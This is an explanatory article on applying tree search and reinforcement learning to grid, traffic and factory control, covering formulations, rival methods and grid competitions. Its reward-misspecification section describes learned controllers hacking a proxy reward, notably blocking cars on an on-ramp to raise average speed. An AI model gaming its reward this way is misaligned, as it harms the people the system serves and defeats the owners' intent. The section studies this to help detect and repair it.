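# Game-playing AI methods in power grids, traffic and manufacturing: uses and safety

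## How game-playing programs work

Computer scientists developed game-playing AI methods to win board games such as Go and chess, and engineers now propose using them to run power grids, road signals, railways, factories and process plants. The best-known program, AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A later version, AlphaZero, mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. These programs search through possible moves and use neural networks to estimate which moves are worth considering and how good a position is.

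Running a power grid is like playing Go in that the number of possible moves is enormous and the effect of a move may show only much later. But Go has exact rules and a lost game harms nobody, whereas a grid is subject to weather and ageing equipment, and hospitals depend on it. The operator (the person who supervises or runs the system) therefore needs evidence before trusting a controller (the program that chooses the system's actions). That evidence may be a simulation result, a field result that the vendor or operator reports, or a result that somebody independent has checked, and these deserve very different weight.

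### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning means training a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. At each step the controller reads the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The system then moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward, a number that stands in for what the owner wants. At a road junction, the state might be the length of each queue, and the action might be choosing which queue gets a green light. The reward might be the negative of the number of cars still waiting, so that fewer waiting cars give a higher reward. In chess, the state is the position on the board, and the reward stays at zero until the game ends.

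Such problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. *Beyond games*, a review of tree search outside games by Kemmerling, Lütticke and Schmitt (2023), explains that the new state must depend only on the previous state and the action taken. Whoever defines the state must therefore include the information that affects how the situation is likely to develop. If a traffic controller's state records queue lengths but omits a lorry that has broken down around the corner, two situations that look identical to the controller will develop differently, and no amount of training on queue lengths will enable it to distinguish them.

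Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. Two quantities help to find a good policy. The state value V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards under a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A controller with accurate action values can take the action with the largest Q. Other methods adjust the policy directly, and actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value together.

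### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by repeatedly simulating sequences of moves, running more simulations of the promising ones. It involves no learning on its own, but it requires a simulator, a computer model that predicts how the real system will respond to an action. In chess, the simulator only has to apply the rules of the game.

The search grows a tree. The root is the present state, each branch is an action, and each node further down is a state that some sequence of actions would lead to. One cycle has four steps:

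1. Select. Starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score, then does the same at the next node, until it reaches a leaf, a node with no branches yet.
2. Expand. It adds branches to the leaf for the actions available there.
3. Evaluate. It estimates how good the leaf is. The classical way is to play on with random moves to the end of the game and note the result. AlphaZero asks its value network instead, a neural network that estimates how well things will go from a given state.
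4. Back up. It carries that estimate back along the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of each branch on the way and updating each branch's average result.

The cycle then starts again from the root, and it repeats until the program has used up its budget of simulations for that move.

Most of the cleverness sits in the selection score. A search that always followed the best average so far would lock on to an early lucky result, and one that spread its effort evenly would waste most of it. AlphaZero scores each action as

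Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that went through the action, and N is how many of them there were. P comes from the policy network, a neural network that gives each available action a probability of being worth trying. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits, divided among three moves:

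| Move | Q | P | N | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.049 | 0.649 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.242 | 0.742 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.409 | 0.809 |

The search tries C next, although C has the worst average, because ten visits are too few to rule it out. If that simulation returns 0.2, C's average drops to 0.382 and its score to 0.759, still slightly above B's 0.743. A second result of 0.2 lowers C's score to 0.716, below B's, so the search tries B next.

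When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. The visit count is more reliable than the average result because a few lucky simulations can give a move a high average, but a move gets many visits only if its results stay good over repeated simulations.

An older selection rule, UCT, does not use P. Its exploration term divides by N alone, so an untried move has an infinite score and every move added to the search tree gets at least one trial. AlphaZero's rule divides by 1 + N, so it does not guarantee that trial. If the example had a fourth move with P = 0.001 and no visits, its score would be 0.015, and the total would have to reach about 160,000 visits before its exploration term matched move A's average of 0.60. Passing over low-rated moves makes the search practical when thousands of moves are available, but a good move may never be simulated if the policy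 network wrongly rates it near zero. Research on automated theorem proving, described by Kemmerling and colleagues, gives this concern some support. The researchers argued that learned policies tend to be confident even where their predictions are poor, which biases the search, and they changed the training to make the policy less confident.

### AlphaZero, self-play and MuZero

The first AlphaGo learned to imitate human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero replaced the human games with self-play, in which a program generates its own training data by playing against itself. AlphaZero extended this method to several board games.

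AlphaZero trains by repeatedly playing games, running a tree search before every move. For each position it stores how the search distributed its visits and, when the game is over, who won. It then adjusts its networks to predict both. In the example above, the policy network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, while the search gave them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its visits. The search looks further ahead than the network can, so its distribution is usually better, and training moves the network's probabilities towards it. The improved networks make later searches stronger, which provides better targets for further training.

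In symbols, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the target value z and the value network's estimate v. The second term, the cross-entropy, compares the search's distribution π with the network's distribution p. For the three moves, the cross-entropy is 1.29 before training and would fall to its minimum, 0.90, if the network matched the search exactly. The last term discourages large network weights θ. Accounts of z differ slightly. Kemmerling and colleagues write z as the value estimate that the search produces. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) say that the original program uses the final result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) as z for every position in that game.

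Self-play works in large part because the program always faces an opponent of its own strength. But the program trains mainly on positions that its own style of play leads to, and researchers found that even weak opponents could beat top Go programs by steering them into unfamiliar positions.

AlphaZero is awkward to use outside games because it needs a ready-made simulator and a single result at the end. MuZero, the next program in the line, relaxes both requirements. It learns its own model from experience, and that model does not have to reproduce the full state. Instead, MuZero compresses what it observes into an internal representation and predicts how this representation changes with each action. The tree search runs inside the learned model, so its plans can be no better than the model's predictions.

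MuZero also handles problems with one player and no natural end, where rewards arrive along the way. As Dorfer and colleagues explain, the policy target stays as it was and the value target becomes

z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿv

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards the program collects over the next n steps, v is the value network's estimate of everything after that, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, rewards of −1, 0 and 2, and an estimate of 5 for the remainder, the target is −1 + 0 + 1.62 + 3.645, or about 4.27. An action that costs something now can still earn a high value if it prevents trouble later. Running a grid or a railway has this shape much more than it has the shape of a chess game.

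### Acting without looking ahead

Many of the controllers that engineers have tried on infrastructure use no search. In model-free learning, the controller relies on what it learned in training. It passes the current state through a network once and takes the action that comes out. Kemmerling and colleagues describe tree search as looking into the future and ordinary reinforcement learning as looking back at the past.

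A widely used example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. PPO runs the current policy for a while, then makes actions more probable if they turned out better than its value network predicted and less probable if they turned out worse. Each round of training gives no further credit for changing a probability beyond a set limit, typically 20 per cent, so raising an action's probability from 0.10 earns no further credit past 0.12. This keeps a few lucky episodes from ruining a policy that was working.

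Although PPO is called "model-free", a PPO controller for a power grid normally learns in a simulator, because training by trial and error on a live grid is unacceptable. For this training, the simulator only has to run forward from its current state. Tree search also needs a simulator, but one that can start from any state the search examines and can be run many times for each decision during operation.

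The choice of method is partly a choice about when to do the computing. Model-free learning does nearly all of it during training and then acts almost instantly, while pure tree search needs no training but must search before every decision. AlphaZero both trains and searches, to try to make better decisions. As a compromise, some of the projects in Kemmerling and colleagues' review use tree search to train a policy network and then run the network by itself, in some cases because a search would take too long for the application.

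Despite AlphaZero's fame, it is not certain that the extra computation leads to better decisions. Kemmerling and colleagues noticed that papers comparing the two approaches tend to favour combining search with networks. They chose not to report those comparisons in detail, and warned that the pattern could arise because researchers publish their successes.

### From Go to public services

When DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in May 2017, it said the team would turn to general algorithms for problems such as finding new cures for diseases and "dramatically reducing energy consumption" (DeepMind, 2017). When it announced AlphaGo Zero that October, it again listed energy among the "structured problems" that similar techniques might suit, but acknowledged that the work was at an early stage (DeepMind, 2017).

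By then the company had already been talking to National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity transmission system. The *Financial Times* reported early discussions in March 2017. Current±'s *National Grid in talks to use AI to help manage supply* reported that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had told the newspaper it would be "amazing" to save 10 per cent of the country's energy use through optimisation, without new infrastructure. National Grid was more guarded, and *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI to Predict* (Environment+Energy Leader, 2017) carried its statement that it was in the "very early stages" of looking at what the two might do together. The coverage contains no report of an agreement, trial or measured saving, so the 10 per cent figure was a hope and belongs in none of the three classes of evidence.

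Those talks had less to do with AlphaGo than readers may assume. DeepMind told the press it wanted to explore using machine learning to predict peaks in supply and demand, so that the grid could use more renewable power. Such forecasts can be very useful to an operator, but unlike AlphaGo, a forecasting system does not choose actions or search a tree. IT Pro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid* cited the precedent that reporters favoured, a 40 per cent cut in the energy used to cool Google's data centres. That result also drew publicity more because it came from the company that made AlphaGo than because of AlphaGo's method.

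Other researchers used the method itself, among them Dorfer and colleagues, who built a grid controller on AlphaZero. Kemmerling and colleagues searched five databases for studies that applied neural-network-guided tree search to something other than a game, and found it in fields from drug design to wireless networks. Infrastructure was a modest part of what they found. Their tables list 18 applications in chemistry, compared with six in energy systems, six in production and one in railway timetabling. They required only some validation of each study's approach, so inclusion does not show that a controller ever ran in service.

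The reviewers' central finding for builders is that AlphaZero often has to be modified for a new problem. Self-play is the first feature to be dropped. A factory schedule has no opponent, and the reviewers could confirm true self-play in only one of the works they covered. Some researchers replace it with what the review calls self-competition, in which the program scores a win (+1) if it beats its own best earlier result on the same problem and a loss (−1) if it falls short. Others use the raw score.

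Averaging the results in each branch of the search causes a subtler problem. A position with one very good continuation and many bad ones is risky against an opponent, but if there is no opponent and no chance involved, the program can choose the good one. Suppose one branch leads to results of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and another leads to four results of 0.5. The first branch has the lower average, 0.3, but contains the best plan. Several groups therefore had their search track the best result found in each branch as well as, or instead of, the average. This is sound when the outcome of each action is certain, but when demand or weather can affect the outcome, the 0.9 may have been luck, and a search that selects for the best result will favour plans that depend on such luck.

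Games end in a win, a draw or a loss, so Q stays within a narrow range and a constant like c = 1.5 makes sense. If the reward is instead a cost in pounds and two plans differ by thousands, an exploration term of 0.4 is too small to matter and the search stops exploring. A common fix is to rescale every Q using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. Developers also have to divide continuous time into steps and reduce continuous settings, such as a valve position, to a short list of options, which loses precision. If a process never ends, they set an artificial end after a fixed number of steps.

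Computing power is a smaller obstacle than AlphaZero's hardware suggests. According to Dorfer and colleagues, AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate its games and another 64 to train its networks. One project in the review used up to 300 graphics processors, but most projects that reported their hardware used what an ordinary organisation could obtain, and a few researchers trained on laptops.

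Shared software is much scarcer. Kemmerling and colleagues found almost no standard implementations outside a few niches such as molecular design, and nearly every team had written its own. Someone judging a controller can therefore learn very little from the label "AlphaZero-based". Two programs with this label may differ in how they train, what they average and whether they have a value network, so the good record of one is weak evidence about the other.

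## Writing an operating problem as a game: states, moves and score

Before a program can search or learn, an engineer has to write the operating problem as a decision process, with states, actions, a transition rule (what happens after each action) and a reward. These choices determine what information the controller has, which actions it can take and what it optimizes for, whichever algorithm is used.

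### From an operating problem to a decision process

The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Draw the boundary. The engineer separates what the controller may change from what it has to accept. A grid controller may switch lines, but it has to accept the weather and the demand for power.
2. Define the state from what the sensors can supply in time.
3. List the actions, leaving out any that the equipment or the law forbids.
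4. Supply the transition rule, normally in the form of a simulator.
5. Write the reward.
6. Choose the time step and the length of an episode, which is one complete run, such as a day of traffic.

On a grid, a topology action changes the connections between lines and equipment at a substation, which reroutes power without changing generation. Redispatch means paying power stations to change their output to reduce the load on a line, and curtailment means telling wind or solar producers to generate less than the weather allows. In a factory, the makespan is the time from the start of the first job in a schedule to the end of the last.

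| | Power grid | Road junction | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Output of each generator, demand at each point, flow and status of each line, connections at each substation | Queue and waiting time on each approach, current signal and how long it has lasted | Jobs waiting, steps completed, machines busy and until when |
| Actions | Topology actions, redispatch, curtailment, charging or discharging batteries | Extend the current green or change to another | Give a waiting job to a free machine, or keep the machine idle |
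| Transition rule | Power-flow equations, plus the next values of demand and generation | Cars arrive, queue and drive off | Processing times, breakdowns and new orders |
| Reward | Credit for staying in operation, minus penalties for overloads and costs | Negative of delay or queue length | Negative of makespan or lateness |
| Time step | 5 minutes | Seconds for choosing a signal, one full cycle for adjusting green times | Often not fixed: a decision whenever a machine becomes free |

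The grid column follows Grid2Op, an open-source simulation package from the French grid company RTE. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) builds a set of standard tests on it. The junction column gives the usual formulation, as in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026). The factory column describes a job shop, where each job visits several machines in a set order.

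The Grid2Op documentation notes that a grid state would strictly qualify for a Markov decision process only if it included all future demand and generation, which is "not possible in practice". A real controller therefore works from a partial view of the state, called an observation, and engineers usually add forecasts or recent measurements to fill some of the gaps.

Actions are hard to handle because there are so many of them. A substation where four lines, two generators and one customer load meet has seven elements, and each can connect to either of two busbars (the metal bars that join equipment together). That makes 128 arrangements, or 64 if mirror images count once, and Marchesini and colleagues count 55 of them as available actions. A single substation in their larger grids has more than 65,000 configurations. To get a manageable list, they used 72 hours of computing to sample actions,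 ranked them by how long the grid survived, and kept the top-ranked ones for the easier tests. This shortcut is sensible, but an action that helps only in a rare emergency could rank low and be dropped, and the controller could then never choose it.

The discount applies once per step, so its effect over a given period depends on the length of the time step. The tests in *RL2Grid* last a month, which is about 8,640 steps of five minutes. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a blackout 24 hours ahead counts for 5.5 per cent of one now. At a junction with five-second steps, the same discount reduces the weight of a delay ten minutes ahead to 30 per cent. Copying a discount to a project with a different time step therefore changes the objective.

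### What board games offered and infrastructure lacks

Go suited these methods because it has exact rules, full information, a perfect simulator and a clear result, and because losing does no harm. Grids, junctions and factories each lack a different mix of these features.

Grids come close to having exact rules because power flows obey known equations. Equipment is less predictable, and Marchesini and colleagues mention a continuing debate about how often switches can safely operate without wearing out. If the model treats switching as free, the controller may cause maintenance costs that its reward doesn't include. At a junction, only the signals follow exact rules, not the drivers. In a factory, the order of the steps is exact, but processing times vary and machines break down.

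Both players in Go see the whole board. A grid company measures its own network well but does not know tomorrow's wind or which line a storm will bring down. *RL2Grid* simulates line failures by disconnecting lines without warning. A junction controller often has less information, because many road sensors only detect cars passing over a fixed point. Factory managers know their orders in advance, except for rush orders. Missing information makes search require more computation. If demand could develop in ten ways, the program has to test each plan against all ten, so the same amount of computation covers a tenth as many plans.

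The rules of Go also serve as a perfect simulator of the game, but every simulator of a grid or a road is approximate, and a search can exploit its errors (the section on checking the simulator covers this).

A game ends in a result that nobody disputes. A blackout is just as clear, but blackouts are too rare for a controller to learn much from them alone, so designers also reward it for keeping power lines well below capacity. In a factory, makespan (the total time to finish a set of jobs) is a clear result, although most owners also care about due dates and energy. A road junction has no agreed result. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of signal control, assesses controllers by four definitions of fairness because the literature has not settled on one.

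Failures on the live system have serious consequences in all three cases, most of all on a grid, so controllers learn mostly in simulators or from past records.

A job shop with reliable processing times is therefore the most like a board game. Controlling a traffic junction differs from a board game mainly in how results are scored, and running a power grid differs mainly in how serious a failure can be.

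### The conventional rivals

Learned search also has to compete with methods that engineers have used for decades, and which need no training.

Mixed-integer programming describes the problem with linear equations and inequalities in which some of the variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 for a closed switch and 0 for an open one. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much faster to solve. No real solution can be better than the answer to this relaxed problem. The solver then splits the problem in two, for instance with the switch open in one half and closed in the other, and repeats the process. Suppose the best schedule so far costs £100 and the relaxed version of one half costs £104. Every schedule in that half costs at least £104, so the solver discards it. If the solver runs out of time, it can still show that its solution is within, say,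 2 per cent of the best possible, a guarantee that AlphaZero does not offer. Mixed-integer programming is the better choice when the problem is close to linear, there is time to solve it and the owner wants evidence of how good the answer is.

In constraint programming, each variable starts with a list of possible values, and the solver removes those that the rules make impossible. Suppose jobs A and B share a machine, each takes three hours, the shift runs from 8:00 to 14:00 and A must be finished by 13:00. If B went first, A could not start until 11:00 and would finish too late. So A goes first, B cannot start before 11:00, and to fit both into the shift A has to start at 8:00. The solver finds this schedule without trying any alternatives. When it can deduce nothing more, it tries a value, continues deducing and backs up if it reaches a contradiction. This works well for schedules with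 many strict rules and few legal solutions, where a learned policy would waste much of its training on illegal ones.

Model predictive control uses a model of the system to plan ahead, carries out only the first step of the plan, measures the result and plans again. A plant controller might plan an hour of valve settings, apply the first minute's setting and then plan the hour that follows. Tree search replans in the same way, but it tries out sequences of separate moves. Model predictive control usually solves equations for continuous settings instead, and it can include limits on temperature or pressure directly. Other methods rarely do better when the settings are continuous, the model is accurate and the planning period is long enough to cover the consequences of an action.

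Learned search is easier to justify when there are a huge number of discrete actions, linear equations don't fit the physics, effects appear late and the answer is needed within seconds. Rerouting a grid has most of these features. Marchesini and colleagues report that existing solvers can't find the best topology for a large grid, and that human operators rely on what has worked before. The benefits must also justify the effort of training, which is more likely for a decision that recurs every five minutes than for a timetable drawn up once a year.

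A learned controller should be compared with the best conventional method, but published studies often omit this comparison. Riehl and colleagues found that earlier work on fair signal control, much of it based on reinforcement learning, often left methods without learning out of its comparisons. Comparing a learned controller only with a fixed-time signal gives little evidence about whether the city needed learning.

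### How a reasonable score goes wrong

Better optimisation does not correct a bad objective. The difficulty is easiest to see at a junction simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose a traffic signal runs on a fixed timetable and has no sensor on the side street. Each hour, 900 cars use the main road and 6 come from the side street. Each green for the side street stops the main road for 30 seconds. If main-road cars arrive evenly and drive off at one per second across two lanes, each stop delays ten cars by an average of 15 seconds, for a total of 150 vehicle-seconds (a vehicle-second is one car delayed by one second). A side-street car waits, on average, half the time between greens.

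| Time between side-street greens | Main-road delay per hour | Side-street delay per hour | Total (vehicle-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 4,500 | 360 | 4,860 |
| 4 minutes | 2,250 | 720 | 2,970 |
| 7 minutes | 1,286 | 1,260 | 2,546 |
| 10 minutes | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |

A controller that minimises total delay picks ten-minute gaps over two-minute ones. Compared with two-minute gaps, this saves each main-road driver four seconds and makes each side-street driver wait four minutes longer on average. A driver who just misses a green waits nearly ten minutes. If the controller could choose any gap, it would pick about seven minutes, which would still mean long waits on the side street.

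The controller has solved the problem correctly, and mixed-integer programming would give the same answer. A city could defend that answer, since total delay is a reasonable way to compare policies. But total delay leaves out things the city probably cares about. Riehl and colleagues cite research that drivers who wait too long may jump red lights, and total delay doesn't include any collisions that result.

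A sensor on the side street helps a great deal, because the controller can serve each car as it arrives. That means stopping the main road about six times an hour, which adds 900 vehicle-seconds of delay, with almost no waiting on the side street. But the conflict returns when the main road gets busier. At 2,160 cars an hour, each 30-second stop adds 675 vehicle-seconds, so serving six cars one by one adds 4,050. If the controller waits until two cars are there, it needs only three stops, which add 2,025 vehicle-seconds, and the first car of each pair waits ten minutes on average, which adds 1,800. The total is 3,825, so minimising delay again means holding a car at a red light until another arrives.

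The proxy reward is the number that a program optimises, and the true reward is what the program's owner wants. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the two, and reward hacking is exploiting that mismatch to score well on the proxy.

### The blocked on-ramp

There had been little systematic work on flawed rewards when Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They deliberately trained controllers on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), then measured each controller's performance on the true reward.

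Their traffic experiments controlled self-driving cars and involved no traffic signals. In the best-known case, cars from an on-ramp had to merge onto a highway. The controller set the acceleration of the self-driving cars, while the rest followed a standard model of human driving. The true aim was short commutes without much acceleration, and four proxies departed from it:

- a penalty on acceleration that was too small;
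- a penalty on lane changes that was too small;
- average speed in place of commuting time;
- speed measured only near the merge.

The weak penalty on acceleration did no harm. With each of the other three, the true reward fell as the controllers became more capable.

Average speed is an imperfect proxy for commuting time, because a controller can raise it by keeping some cars stopped. When controllers were scored on average speed, those with small neural networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. In a made-up example with 20 cars, if merging slows every car to 22 metres per second, the average speed is 22. If one car stays on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 25, the average is 23.75, even though the passenger in the stopped car never gets to work.

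Pan and colleagues varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the setting. In four of the nine cases, including the three harmful traffic ones, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, and the proxy reward jumped while the true reward dropped. They called these changes phase transitions. Someone who tested only the smaller controllers would have seen no gradual decline to warn them. When the traffic controller could set acceleration in finer steps, its true reward also fell, though its proxy reward stayed about the same.

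Checking in advance whether the proxy correlates with the true reward gives little protection, because the check covers only behaviour seen so far and a stronger optimiser searches outside that range. In most of the cases examined, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated early in training and after it, and hacking still happened. Only the average-speed proxy showed a negative correlation.

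Researchers also tested automatic detectors that flagged large differences between a controller's actions and those of a trusted one. A detector that guesses at random will rate a bad controller as more suspicious than a good one 50 per cent of the time. On the average-speed problem, three detectors did so 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

These results are old and the networks were tiny (the trusted controller for the average-speed problem had a single hidden layer of four units), so we can't infer anything about a modern controller from the sizes at which behaviour changed. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm, so greater capability does not always make a flawed reward dangerous. But the mechanism does not depend on the size of the network. Any optimiser strong enough to find that blocking the ramp raises its score has an incentive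 to block it.

Later researchers have turned the on-ramp into a standard test. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses it to give reward hacking a more practical definition. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A controller is reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy. Blocking the ramp counts as reward hacking because total commuting time is longer than with human drivers. A city can apply the same test by comparing a new controller with its existing signals on the outcomes it cares about. It has to measure those outcomes independently of the reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general account of the field, advises developers to log real task measurements separately.

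*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method for correcting a flawed reward, or proxy. The method trains a controller on the proxy, pairs its runs with runs from a reference controller, gets feedback on which run in each pair is better and learns a correction to add to the proxy. It then retrains the controller and repeats the cycle. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's, on the assumption that most flawed rewards score bad behaviour too highly.

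The method did well on Pan's settings overall, but in traffic it matched the best alternative without a statistically significant advantage. The comparisons came from the true reward, with some randomness added, and not from people. This is common in such research and saves a lot of money, but it doesn't show whether traffic engineers could judge the pairs as consistently.

### What the remedies cost

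The most common remedy is to put several objectives into the reward. The controllers in *RL2Grid* receive

R = α · survival + β · line margin + η · cost

where the cost term is zero or negative and the weights α, β and η say how much each part matters. Somebody has to choose those weights, and the choice affects results, as a comparison of reward functions on a 14-substation grid shows in the next section.

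*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (Islam and Li, 2025) provides some evidence that adding terms to the score can help neglected roads. Islam and Li simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where self-driving cars decide whether to stop or go, and added a penalty for unequal queues. Under an earlier learned controller with no fairness term, the average wait on the worst-served approach stayed above a minute for 270 to 437 seconds at a stretch, out of 500 seconds measured. Under the new controller, it stayed above a minute for 140 to 255 seconds, and average waits across the network also fell. However, the new controller also had better information about possible collisions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the fairness term. Islam and Li set the weights by hand after preliminary trials.

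Some problems only become visible once a controller is running in simulation. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Noise Injection* (Velasquez Ortiz, Lárraga Ramírez and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, addresses signals that change too early in response to small random variations in traffic. It adds a penalty for premature changes to a score that also includes queue length. Such a term is easy to add, but each one brings another weight to set, and the designer must first notice the problem.

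The same weight also has different effects at different traffic volumes. In the junction example without a sensor, counting side-street delay 3.1 times makes the best gap four minutes at 900 cars an hour and about eight and a half minutes at 2,160. A city that chose the weight in light traffic would therefore get a longer gap than it expected at rush hour.

A score can sometimes be improved simply by changing what it counts. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulation of seven junctions in Atlanta, counts only each car's delay at its current junction. If the reward included delay from earlier junctions, main-road cars would arrive with accumulated delay and take priority over side-street cars.

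A cap on the longest wait is easier to explain to the public than a weight, because the city can say that nobody waits more than four minutes. At 900 cars an hour, the cap raises total delay from 2,546 to 2,970 vehicle-seconds, about one extra second for each main-road driver. At 2,160 cars an hour, it doubles total delay, from 5,400 to 10,845 vehicle-seconds. The city has to decide whether to accept the extra delay on the main road in exchange for the guarantee on the side street.

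The cap also has to apply to the right quantity. *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles* (2024) subtracts a large penalty when a side-street queue exceeds a threshold. That penalty would not help the side street in the example, where ten minutes of waiting produces a queue of one car on average. In the same paper, the penalty made training faster but hardly changed the finished controller, so a penalty in the reward is no evidence that the controller will behave differently on the road.

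Training methods can adjust a penalty automatically, raising it while the controller breaks a limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. According to Marchesini and colleagues, these methods handle limits on a total over time more easily, but grid limits usually apply at every moment. A controller can meet a limit on the total and still overload a line badly for ten minutes. A limit that must never be broken should not depend on the reward at all, and a later section describes how to enforce it from outside.

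Riehl and colleagues show how hard it is to tell whether a fairness remedy has worked. They reconstructed SCOOT and SCATS, two conventional signal systems used in hundreds of cities, modified the reconstruction to account for accumulated waiting time, and simulated five junctions in the German city of Esslingen. They report that fairness improved without a loss of efficiency. One of their tables shows average delay falling from 127 to 114 seconds with the main modification, but another, which separates main roads from side roads, shows averages rising slightly on both, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In both tables, the longest delay under the unmodified system was roughly five to seven times the average, a gap that a buyer who sees only average delay would miss.

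Review by operators can catch problems that no one thought to put into the reward. An experienced traffic engineer who watched the on-ramp simulation would notice the stopped cars within minutes, although average speed looked excellent. Review takes skilled staff time and has to be repeated, because the abrupt changes Pan reported mean that approval of one controller does not carry over to a larger or retrained version. Reviewers also see only a sample of situations, so they should select some for the worst outcomes, such as the longest individual wait, the most heavily loaded line or the latest order. A random hour at the example junction would probably look fine, since 900 of its 906 drivers are barely delayed.

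## Power grids: rerouting electricity by tree search

The case for learned search is stronger for rerouting power on a grid than for the other two problems in the last section. Researchers have tested learned search on this task since 2019 in public competitions on simulated grids. Meanwhile, grid companies have built tools for the same task that search without learning, and at least one has reached a control room.

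### Congestion and N-1 security

A line is congested when it would have to carry more power than it safely can. An overloaded line heats up, sags towards the ground and may damage equipment, so protection devices disconnect it. Its power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. A chain of these disconnections can end in a blackout.

Power divides among all the routes between two places, so operators cannot send it down a line of their choice. A route with half the impedance (opposition to the current) of another carries twice as much power. Suppose two power stations beside substation A produce 60 megawatts (MW) each, and two lines carry the combined 120 MW to a city. The shorter line has half the impedance of the longer one, so it carries 80 MW and the longer line carries 40 MW. If each line has a limit of 70 MW, the shorter one is overloaded.

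The grid company can relieve the overload with redispatch. It pays the stations at A to produce 15 MW less and a station near the city to produce 15 MW more, and the two lines then carry 70 and 35 MW. Or it can use a topology action, splitting substation A so that one station and the shorter line are on the first busbar, and the other station and the longer line are on the second. Each line then carries 60 MW, at almost no cost.

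The drawback of the split is that each station now depends on a single line. This matters because grid companies follow a rule called N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. Three identical lines with limits of 100 MW can carry 300 MW together, but the rule allows only 200 MW, so that two lines can carry all the power if the third fails. A topology action that relieves a line now may remove a connection that the grid would need after a failure, so each candidate action must be checked against every possible failure. On a grid with 186 lines, checking line failures alone takes 187 load-flow calculations (of how much power each line carries) instead of one.

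### Competitions on a simulated grid

The French grid company RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to explore whether reinforcement learning could help operators. All but the first ran on Grid2Op, RTE's simulator. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), covers the rules and the entrants.

In Grid2Op, a line that stays above its limit for too long disconnects automatically. By default, a controller may change one substation and one line in each five-minute step, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. The run ends as soon as any customer load or power station loses its connection. Researchers usually report steps survived, the share of the test period that the controller completes before the run ends. The simulator handles voltage and the balance between supply and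 demand, so controllers only have to deal with overloads.

| Competition | Substations | What was new | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Topology actions only | Two winners, both using reinforcement learning |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance, about 65,000 actions | Actor-critic method |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | Redispatch, line attacks (on 36), more renewables (on 118) | Policy network, with its top suggestions simulated |
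| 2021 | 36 | Controller must warn the operator before it fails | Policy network with many added rules |
| 2022 | 118 | Batteries and a carbon-neutral energy mix | AlphaZero with redispatch |
| 2023 | 118 | Repeat of 2022 | PPO with redispatch |

The basic game has no N-1 rule, but the line attacks are a rough substitute. An "opponent" program disconnects lines without warning, and if the controller has left no spare capacity, a blackout is likely.

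### The 2022 winner

The AlphaZero controller that won in 2022 came from enliteAI, a company in Vienna. Dorfer and colleagues built it for a simulated grid with 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. They made several changes to AlphaZero, mostly to make training practical on 64 processor cores and one graphics processor.

The grid has 72,958 possible topology actions, which would have made both the policy network and the search tree too wide. The team first ran a brute-force search, which tries every action in simulation and takes the best one. They kept only the 2,000 actions it chose most often.

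The controller acts to relieve the grid only when the most heavily loaded line passes 98 per cent of its limit. Below that, it does nothing or moves the grid back towards its default layout, in which no substation is split. Each node in the search tree is a moment when a line has passed this threshold, and the simulator runs through the periods in between without branching. A path of five actions can therefore cover many hours of grid time, instead of the 25 minutes it would cover if the tree branched at every five-minute step.

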